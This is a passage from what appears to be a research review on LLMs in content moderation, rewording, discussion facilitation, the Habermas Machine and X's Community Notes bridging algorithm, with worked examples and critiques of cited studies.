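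According to the same report, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter. For every 100 billion posts, that could mean almost 100 million wrong removals. Most posts break no rule and are unlikely to be removed, so a user whose post was removed can learn almost nothing from this figure about whether the removal was a mistake. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its apps. If the measuring system misses the same violations as the enforcement system, those violations will not appear in the statistics.

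### Explanation and appeal

The Oversight Board, a body of experts that Meta created to review its content decisions, found that automated systems handle context poorly and misapply the rules as a result (Oversight Board, 2024). After Meta announced its plan, the board's co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

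On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLM moderation across the industry. In its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for evidence on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how appeals should work, and how outsiders can audit the systems. The Board has had early access to Meta's system, which should make its report better informed than most outside research. But the access is confidential, so readers may have to take some of the findings on trust.

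Critics do not all want the same correction. In its submission, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, worries about abuse that models miss. It describes a video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. Instructing a model to look harder for hidden meanings might catch this post, but it could also make the model wrongly flag more jokes and reclaimed slurs.

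Better explanations are among the main benefits the Board hopes for, and an LLM can write more than "you broke our rules". It is less clear whether the author can learn from its reasons why the post was removed. When Chance and Chang put definitions in the prompt, the models' reasons drew heavily on the wording of those definitions, whichever verdict they gave. Different models also gave similar reasons even when their verdicts differed. A fluent explanation can therefore do little more than restate the policy.

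Citations are more useful. In the Bluesky test, pairs of models cited similar rules when they agreed on a verdict and noticeably different ones when they disagreed, so the citations carried some information about the verdicts. A citation doesn't prove that the cited rule caused the decision, but an author who learns that the model applied clause 1 can at least reply that the "clowns" were councillors and that clause 2 allows the insult.

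Neumann and colleagues argue that someone must be accountable for that reply. A model can't take responsibility for a decision, so they think it should only assist human moderators. At Meta's scale, this would mean hiring a great many people or leaving many more posts alone. A weaker version would let models make the initial decision but guarantee that a person decides any appeal. Meta promises this for appeals over disabled accounts, but didn't promise it for a single deleted post in its March announcements.

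Sending an appeal back to the same model would rarely help, although it would be cheaper. Chance and Chang asked each model about the same post three times, and each gave nearly identical reasons every time. They warn that this consistency shows how decisive a model is and should not be taken as agreement between independent attempts. An independent review needs a person, or at least a different model.

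## Rewording, prompting and mediating instead of removing

Even when a post breaks a rule, removing it also deletes the parts that don't. If the newspaper removes the shelter comment that begins "Only an idiot", readers also lose its implied question about how the council chose the site. A platform can instead ask the author to reconsider, suggest other wording or bring a facilitator into the discussion. The value of these options depends partly on how much harm removal does.

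### What removal takes out of a debate

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, simulated the effect of removing toxic posts from online discussion. They took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US Twitter users and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. Then they deleted every tweet above a chosen threshold and measured how much the remaining content differed from the original.

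Their measure uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. The numbers work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings lie close together. In the researchers' example, "The CEO resigned yesterday" lies close to "The chief executive stepped down last night", and "A possum stole my hamburger" lies far from both. Their model gave each tweet 768 coordinates, so the debate's 5 million tweets form a cloud of points in 768 dimensions.

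Deleting tweets at random thins the cloud but keeps its shape. Deleting one side of an argument changes the shape, and the Bhattacharyya distance measures by how much. It starts from the overlap between two distributions, *p* and *q*:

overlap = ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The distance is −ln(overlap), so identical clouds have a distance of 0. If both clouds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve extended to many dimensions), this works out as

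distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln( det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂) ), with Σ = (Σ₁ + Σ₂) ÷ 2.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the cloud before and after the removal. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices, which describe how widely the points spread in each direction, and the determinant (det) of each matrix gives the overall spread as a single number. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second grows when the spread changes. The paper omits the logarithm from the second term, which must be a mistake, because two identical clouds would then have a distance of ½ instead of 0.

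Suppose there is one dimension, the centre doesn't move, and the variance halves from 1 to 0.5. The first term is 0, and the distance is ½ ln(0.75 ÷ √0.5) ≈ 0.03, which is quite small.

The tweets that scored above 0.8 made up 3% of the sample, and removing them produced a distance of about 0.07. (The text gives 0.7, but the charts show about 0.07.) To put this distance in context, Habibi and colleagues compared it with the effect of deleting whole subjects. They used software to sort the tweets into 67 topics, such as taxes, guns and vaccines, and then deleted topics at random. Deleting four topics removed twice as many tweets as the toxicity filter but distorted the debate about as much. Deleting random tweets had practically no effect. To get an approximate upper limit, the researchers also deleted the tweets furthest from the centre of the cloud. The toxicity filter caused about 20% as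 much distortion as that.

Nearly all of the distance (96%) came from a reduction in the cloud's spread, which suggests that the filter tended to remove unusual posts and leave the debate more uniform. Insults against politicians lost the largest share of tweets, but racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter were also among the topics that lost most. The pattern held with other embedding models, with toxicity scores from Detoxify and OpenAI, and with German and Italian tweets.

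### Lost subjects or lost swear words?

A sceptic could reply that swear words also affect a tweet's position in the cloud. The distance might then show only that a filter for rude language removes rude language, as intended.

To test this, Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5, making as few changes as possible. The average score of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Rewording them changed the cloud less than deleting them did. If rude wording explained the whole distortion, both should have changed it equally, so the deleted tweets must have contained something besides rudeness.

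In a second test, the researchers compared the embeddings of highly toxic tweets with those of their polite versions and found the ten main directions in which they differed. They then removed those directions from all the embeddings, so that tone no longer affected a tweet's position. Deleting the toxic tweets still caused substantial distortion, though somewhat less than before. Tone therefore explains part of the distortion, but much of it comes from losing what people were talking about.

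Rewording preserves little when a tweet is only an insult. It helped most on topics where toxic language was present but not central to the discussion.

Rewording can also fail in two opposite ways, and the paper's examples include both. One tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of serious crimes. The reworded version says only that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial, so the author's claim is lost. Another tweet proposed putting gay people, Black people and Mexicans on an island together. The reworded version uses more respectful names for some of the groups but keeps the proposal. Like the polite slur in the shelter thread, the reworded tweet is still hostile, but a toxicity filter is now less likely to catch it.

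The researchers report an average similarity of 0.97 between the original and reworded tweets, where 1 is a perfect match. Two randomly chosen tweets already score roughly 0.7, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. A site that wants to reword posts would need people to check whether the new versions still make the same claims.

The simulation also leaves out how users react. When abuse is removed, people who had kept quiet may start to speak, and abusive users may moderate their language or leave. Either reaction would change the debate again. Twitter had already removed some posts before the researchers collected the data, so they measured the effect of additional filtering. The distance also counts the loss of Nazi slogans in the same way as the loss of people's accounts of racism, so somebody still has to decide which losses matter.

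### Asking the author to think again

A prompt before posting leaves the wording to the author. Twitter began testing such prompts in 2020, asking users to reconsider replies that its software had flagged as potentially offensive. Coral's warning to commenters worked similarly. Users could learn from these early prompts that something might be wrong with a comment, but not how to improve it.

An LLM can suggest improvements to a comment before the user posts it. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes an experiment on a purpose-built social media site. Participants wrote a comment, and GPT-4.1 suggested how to make it more intellectually humble, which roughly means more open about the limits of one's own knowledge. They could then post their original, the suggested version or something in between. Participants in the control group posted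 their comments without feedback.

The researchers kept both the comment each person intended to post and the one they posted, so they could distinguish people who changed their comment from people who would have written humbly anyway. However, the replies came from AI characters, each with an assigned gender, age and occupation. The experiment can therefore show whether suggestions change what people post, but not whether humbler posts improve a conversation between people.

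Humility is also a debatable goal. Suppose a resident complains that the council held its only hearing at ten on a Tuesday morning, which she knows to be true. If a prompt leads her to write "I may be wrong, but the timing seemed a little inconvenient" instead, her comment becomes humbler but less useful to the council.

### Rewording in arguments about guns

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested suggested rewording in online text chats between pairs of people who disagreed about gun laws. In October 2022, 1,574 people in the United States took part. In some pairs, the researchers gave one person an assistant based on GPT-3.

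When this person wrote a message longer than four words, the assistant held it back and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one made the message more polite. The person could send or edit any of these, or keep the original. The assistant intervened again at every second turn, even if the message was already friendly.

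According to the paper, participants accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, or two-thirds. But it elsewhere counts 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so the acceptance rate is uncertain. The suggestions mainly benefited the other person in the chat. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect opponents and let them argue their case. In chats long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

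The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations more highly, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners'. The assistant did not shift anyone's views on gun laws compared with the control chats. This is some evidence against manipulation, but a test on one subject with one set of instructions can't rule it out for other subjects or instructions.

Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the planned length, so Argyle and colleagues compared chats of equal length in the two conditions. This comparison assumes that the suggestions did not affect who stayed. If they had driven away the angriest people, the remaining chats would have looked friendlier for that reason alone. Several checks supported this assumption. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect.

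"Quality" in this experiment meant feeling understood and respected. A restatement usually shows that someone has listened, but GPT-3 could write one for a person who had barely read the message. Part of what the partners appreciated may therefore have come from GPT-3 and not from their opponent's attention.

### Whose voice is it afterwards?

The most obvious objection to rewording is that it puts words in people's mouths. Argyle and colleagues compared the topics of the original and reworded messages and found no significant difference. But this test is too coarse to answer the objection, since a message can still be about background checks after becoming much less forceful.

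Their other answer is consent, because participants could always keep their own words. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gives reason to doubt that consent protects people's voices very well. In its main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them, based on their rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but people changed it only 23% of the time, and usually very little. Some drafts were no doubt accurate, but as the title indicates, the assistance distorted how others perceived the users and their opinions.

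People who accept suggestions from the same few models may also begin to sound alike. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI drafting tool in several countries before Australia, so researchers could compare petitions written with and without access during the eleven-week gap. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that access made petitions more similar. Their vocabulary and style became closer to those of earlier successful petitions, but they were no more likely to reach thresholds for signatures or comments. The same was true among people who had written petitions both before and after the tool arrived, so a change in who used the site does not explain the results.

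A system trained on the features of successful or "constructive" comments can reproduce those features without the qualities that made the original comments succeed.

A more civil tone also need not bring people's opinions closer. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that ChatGPT made political discussions less hostile and toxic but more polarised in content. Replies written with AI help tended to follow the political leaning of the post they answered. Even comments classified as written by people became more civil, perhaps because people adapt to the tone around them. However, if the classifier mistook some AI-written comments for human ones, the human comments would look more civil than they were.

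This outcome counts as a success if "constructive" means that adversaries argue without abuse, but not if it means that politer conversation leads to compromise.

### Facilitators who can join every conversation

A facilitator works on the whole discussion rather than rewording single messages, by asking someone to explain a point, summarising disagreements or inviting quiet people to speak. Few groups would pay a professional to facilitate a five-minute chat, but using an LLM costs very little.

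*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compares LLM facilitators with no facilitator. In each round, participants made an initial allocation of money to charities, discussed it as a group, and then made a final one. Each group experienced different facilitation conditions in random order. This avoids comparing a talkative group with a shy one, but a group that learns good habits from a facilitator may keep them in the next round. The design also can't show whether an LLM does better than a simple automatic message asking everyone to speak.

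In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), some groups had a human facilitator, a sixth participant who received the same instructions as the LLM. This allows a fair comparison between an LLM and an ordinary person, but provides little evidence about trained professionals. The LLM was scheduled to intervene six times in each discussion, and participants could also call on it by typing its name. Across 70 groups, it made 394 of its 420 scheduled interventions.

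A fixed schedule is convenient for an experiment, but it leaves out one of the hardest parts of facilitation, knowing when to keep quiet. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared expert facilitators' and LLMs' judgments about when to step in. The LLMs were far too eager to intervene, and the experts were more cautious. Both were more certain when they judged that a discussion needed no help. An LLM that decides when to speak is therefore likely to interrupt too much, at least until someone tunes it against the judgments of experienced facilitators.

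Some evidence suggests that a facilitator can draw in people who would otherwise contribute less. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* reports that a conversational agent had this effect in Afghanistan. The result is encouraging given the difficult setting, but counting contributions does not show whether people who speak more often are taken more seriously, so they may still face what Young calls internal exclusion.

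A facilitator can also introduce arguments that a group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot named Alex in two trials in July and December 2024. Groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether AI should be used in healthcare. Some participants saw only the name "Alex", and others saw a label such as "Moderator" or "AI Moderator". The bot broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI, so a platform has little reason to hide that its bot is one.

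The bot needs some way to choose which missing argument to add. In the shelter thread, it could bring up property values or people dying of cold. Both would broaden the discussion but push it in different directions. Publishing the bot's instructions would help people notice a slant, but might not reveal one that comes from the model itself.

Changing what a group talks about may be easier than changing how its members treat each other. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* describes a live trial by Cho and others, who gave LLM facilitators prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The facilitators adapted their guidance to individual users, but this alone did not improve cooperation or mutual respect among participants.

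### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants write privately to the system instead of talking to each other, and it drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. Human mediators sometimes also meet each party separately.

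A typical group had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts.
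5. The participants ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
6. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

The voting rule in the simulated election matters a great deal. Suppose five residents are deciding what to say about the shelter, and the system predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
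|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Open it as planned | Open it, with a review after six months | Find another site |
| Two | Find another site | Open it, with a review after six months | Open it as planned |
| One | Open it, with a review after six months | Open it as planned | Find another site |

If only first choices count, the review comes last with one vote. But in a direct contest it beats either of the other statements by three votes to two. A ranked-choice rule such as the Schulze method selects the statement that wins all its direct contests, if there is one. The system's rule also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is important because a language model may produce ten versions of the same compromise.

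The simulated election seems to be the most valuable part of the system. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, reports that the election contributed more than any other component to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. In the original study, the small specialised model also predicted people's preferences better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model of the time.

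### How well it worked

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler's team recruited 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

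Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of motivated amateurs, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine did modestly better overall and took seconds rather than minutes to write a statement.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger one, so a group split 80 to 20 has an agreement score of 60. After the mediated rounds, the score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

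In a control experiment, 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Mediation therefore had an effect beyond that of exchanging opinions. The experiment doesn't show that AI mediation is better than conversation, because the control participants couldn't reply to each other either. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come more from the procedure than from the AI.

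Finally, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

### Minorities, framing and the aim of agreement

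A group statement can leave out the people who disagree with it. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place opinions and statements on a line from "agree" to "disagree". On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The criticism stage seems to have helped the minority, presumably because dissatisfied people had more to criticise.

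This is good evidence that the statements did not simply repeat the majority's view, but it doesn't show that they preserved the minority's reasons. Suppose one resident opposes the shelter because no bus runs there at night. A statement that "some residents remain opposed" moves towards the "disagree" end of the line but omits the one fact the council could act on. Participants' support also grew more often for the majority position (in 29–32% of rounds) than for the minority position (20–26%).

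A mediator can also steer a group by the way it frames the issue. The researchers checked whether groups shifted towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. In the citizens' assembly, the estimate suggested some influence but could easily have arisen by chance, so a modest effect remains possible. The test covered only which side a statement favoured, but a mediator can also influence people through the reasons or the question it chooses. An LLM generated the candidate questions for this study, although the researchers vetted them.

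Some critics object to consensus as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. Mouffe, who regards lasting disagreement as the substance of democratic politics, would object even more strongly. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing all of its views. This answers part of the objection, but the system still selects statements by their predicted approval, and vague statements are often easy to approve.

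Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues in work that the same paper cites that the target, the training data and the voting rule all reflect ideas about what deliberation is for. For the voting rule, suppose five people would give statement A scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and statement B scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. A has the higher average, 7.4 against 6.8, and would also win a vote by four to one. B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. Data about people's preferences cannot settle which rule is fair. An earlier version of the system experimented with both kinds of rule.

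*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine removes much of that side. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation gives participants little chance to build trust or empathy, though it may help them speak frankly. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A committee that has to agree on a text may not need to talk directly, but neighbours who will live beside the shelter for years may need the trust and empathy that conversation can build more than an agreed text.

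### From five people to a public consultation

These systems are most attractive for consultations too large for any human mediator. Tessler and colleagues open the 2026 paper with the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultation helped produce a fairer formula with ten variables, but the process took 20 years.

Their original experiments had at most five people in each group. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check the statements at each level for views that the model had invented, which would be much easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

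Summarising in layers creates a new risk of losing rare but important points. If only one table mentions the missing night bus, and each round has an 80% chance of keeping that point, the chance that it survives all three rounds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An organiser could reduce the risk by publishing the table statements alongside the final one and asking people to report what is missing.

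Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the system's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct mistakes, and cite Jigsaw's "sensemaking" tools as an example of software that could help. Such corrections matter most for people who write in a non-standard dialect or struggle to express their views, because the model may predict their preferences less accurately, so their votes in the simulated election would go to the wrong statements.

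A consultation doesn't have to end in one statement. On Polis, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The platform groups participants by their voting patterns and shows where the groups agree and disagree. *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes such displays as a way to promote consensus, but they also keep the disagreements visible. However, votes on short statements reveal little about people's reasons. *Habermolt* (2026) cites another approach, by Fish and others, which selects several statements and guarantees proportional representation. If ten statements are selected, a group making up a tenth of the participants could expect one to represent it, provided its members agree closely enough.

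None of these methods checks whether the opinions are true. The virtual assembly had no expert witnesses, and if participants are ill-informed, the Habermas Machine can produce an ill-informed statement that everyone likes. A council that used it for the shelter would need to give residents the facts about sites, costs and opening hours before they wrote anything.

People also need time to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* identifies this as the remaining bottleneck and proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. That would let busy people take part, including those who couldn't attend the Tuesday hearing. But a resident whose representative does all the reading may never see the argument that would have changed her mind, and the representative would have to guess whether that argument would have persuaded her.

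## Ranking by agreement across political divides

The Habermas Machine searches for one text that a small group can accept. In bridging-based ranking, a platform applies a similar test to everything it shows, and moves an item up when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) sets out the theory behind this kind of ranking. It defines a bridging system as one that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Its examples include social media feeds, tools that collect responses from large groups, and discussions with a human facilitator, all of which allocate attention. A facilitator does this by deciding whose point the group takes up next, while a feed uses a formula. The aim is to make room for productive conflict as well as cooperation, so a post can bridge a divide without proposing a compromise.

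*Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, argues that platforms control so much attention that politicians and journalists adapt to whatever a feed rewards, and that engagement-based ranking rewards division. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and letting users choose their own ranking still rewards people who try to divide others. The brief therefore recommends making bridging the default and letting the affected public decide what feeds should reward. Its objections to the alternatives are reasonable, but only experiments can show whether bridging does better.

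### Approval given and approval predicted

A platform can ask opposed groups what they think of an item, as X does with Community Notes, or it can have a model predict their reaction. The Habermas Machine does both, with a simulated election followed by a real vote. Jigsaw's bridging attributes score only the qualities of a text, so they are further removed from approval.

Actual approval is better evidence than predicted approval, but it takes time to collect and depends on who rates. A prediction is available as soon as somebody posts, which matters for a feed with millions of new items. However, the model may have little information about some groups, and authors can learn to write comments that it scores highly. In the shelter thread, a model might predict that both sides would welcome the comment "The shelter opens at seven in the evening, when the school is empty." That prediction would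 be wrong for parents whose children have football practice there at seven.

### The formula behind Community Notes

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note that corrects a misleading post or adds context to it, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Most users see the note only if the system finds enough agreement between raters who usually disagree. The system ranks the notes, not the posts.

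The core model predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to approve of notes, so a "helpful" from someone who approves of nearly everything counts for less. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The model predicts a higher rating when the two viewpoints have the same sign and a lower one when they differ.

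The system starts with arbitrary values, compares its predictions with the real ratings, and adjusts all the values to minimize the errors. It receives no information about anyone's politics. People end up close together or far apart depending on how similarly they rate the same notes. Which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary. The calculation covers roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*), which means about 9 million values, and X repeats it every hour.

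To see why the note's own helpfulness decides publication, suppose that the mean plus leniency is 0.4 for every rater, and that raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 gives note A a rating of 1, and everyone at −1 gives it 0:

1 = 0.4 + helpfulness + viewpoint

0 = 0.4 + helpfulness − viewpoint

Adding the two lines gives 1 = 0.8 + 2 × helpfulness, so note A's helpfulness is 0.1 and its viewpoint is 0.5. Each side gives note B an average of 0.8, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

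Now suppose 90% of the raters are on A's side. Note A has an average rating of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and note B still has 0.8. A simple average would put A first, but B has the higher helpfulness score, 0.4 to 0.1.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the same calculation as drawing a line through points on a chart, with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The line's slope gives the note's viewpoint, and the line's height in the middle of the chart gives the note's helpfulness. More supporters at one end add points there but don't raise the line's height in the middle.

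### Why a good note also needs many ratings

The example leaves out regularisation, a penalty that keeps values close to zero until there is enough evidence to move them. X penalises helpfulness and leniency five times as heavily as viewpoints. When either a note's quality or its politics could explain its support, the model therefore tends to attribute that support to politics.

Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to the note's helpfulness:

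helpfulness = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

"Average support" is what remains of the ratings after subtracting the mean, the raters' leniency and the effect of viewpoints. A note with 10 ratings needs an average support of 0.76 to reach a helpfulness of 0.40, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Note B, with an average support of 0.4, would have a helpfulness of 0.34 after 50 ratings and would stay below 0.40 however many more it received.

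A favourable rating can hurt a note if it adds less than 0.40 of support, because it then increases the number of ratings by more than it helps the total. Selvam and colleagues found a related fault, in which an additional "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score by tilting the line.

### Thresholds and extra rules

Under the core model, X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A fails both tests. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more.

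X (2025) describes further rules in its ranking documentation. The core model runs twice, and before the second run it drops raters who have no record of recognising notes that bridge perspectives. A note must meet a higher threshold if more people tag it "incorrect" than expected, given how likely each of them was to use that tag. X marks a note "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side give it an average of 0.4 or less and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. Other versions of the model cover particular regions and topics.

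After a note passes, X waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings before showing it, and up to 180 minutes if another model predicts that the note will lose its approval. A note's status can change for two weeks after its author writes it. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them.

The rater filter keeps out careless and purely partisan raters, but it also favours people who agree with the consensus. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite an argument by Alimohammadi and others that such systems push minority raters towards the majority's view. Their alternative is to weight raters by the reliability of their past ratings, whether or not the majority agreed with those ratings.

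Outsiders can examine all of this because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), for example, reproduces the algorithm and uses a note's viewpoint to measure how polarised its ratings are.

### From the first tests to today's results

Birdwatch originally used majority rule. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) introduces the bridging model and reports a test of it during a limited US rollout, in which representative samples of Twitter users saw randomly selected notes. People with different politics found the algorithm's chosen notes helpful, and the notes also improved readers' understanding of the posts.

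Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares English-language notes from the eight months before the switch with those from the seven months after. The comparison is useful, but it can't isolate the algorithm's effect because Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which changed what people wrote notes about.

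Later research shows that notes work well once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which the spread of misleading posts fell by 62%. It also cites an expert review that judged 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X's parent company, but other researchers conducted these studies.

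Many notes arrive too late to have much effect. According to Laprevotte, they appear on average 26 hours after the post, and earlier research found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by then. If a note cuts only the remaining 20% of reposts by 46%, it prevents about 9% of the total, though this rough estimate combines figures from different studies. It fits another finding Laprevotte cites, that the rollout of Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misinformation only to a limited extent.

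Most notes are never published. Laprevotte gives a publication rate of 9%, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives 10.9%. Many of the others should not be published, but some just get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every test of the core model except the helpfulness threshold. About a third had enough average support to pass if they had received more ratings of the same kind. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

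Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings match or beat those of each of five notes that X published earlier on eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of ratings on each side. The note must still do so if it receives one more strongly negative rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. When X invited contributors to rate notes at random, 85.8% of their clear verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's own published notes. Notes that both systems published typically appeared about an hour earlier under the new rule.

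### Notes written by AI

X has also tried to increase the supply of notes. Since September 2025, it has let outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes, which human contributors rate like any others.

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It predicts which of the posts that users have questioned are likely to receive a published note. Two versions of the Grok model research each post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. The remaining notes are submitted to raters, whose approval decides which ones are published. The system checks the ratings every minute and can delete an unpromising note after only three ratings. In June 2026 it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in its widest feed, submitted notes on 8,981 of them and had notes published on 946.

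That month the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, but used only 22% of contributors' ratings. This efficiency is valuable because raters' time is the scarcest resource in Community Notes. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work. Daily published notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, which supports this description. But if the Community Writer supplies 52% of published notes, everyone else supplies at most 89 of the 186 notes now published for every 100 before. Human writers may therefore be publishing somewhat fewer notes than they used to, although the two percentages come from different months.

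Independent evidence suggests that raters like AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. Raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably, even though X labelled them as AI-written. The AI notes also scored higher when the researchers compared only raters who had rated every note on a post, which reduces the effect of timing. Raters found the AI notes less opinionated and better sourced. This is strong evidence that an LLM can write notes that opposed groups accept, but the ratings do not directly measure accuracy.

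### Adoption by Meta and other platforms

Meta has adopted X's approach on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, says the feature is fully live only in the United States, where it has replaced Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. Meta is starting tests in 16 Latin American countries, but will not publish notes or end fact-checking there until it is confident the system works.

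Contributors on Meta's apps must submit ten ratings before their ratings count. Each note must link to a source and can have up to 500 characters. A post's author can't remove a note but can ask different contributors to review it. A published note does not reduce how widely a post can spread, so any effect depends on what readers do after seeing it.

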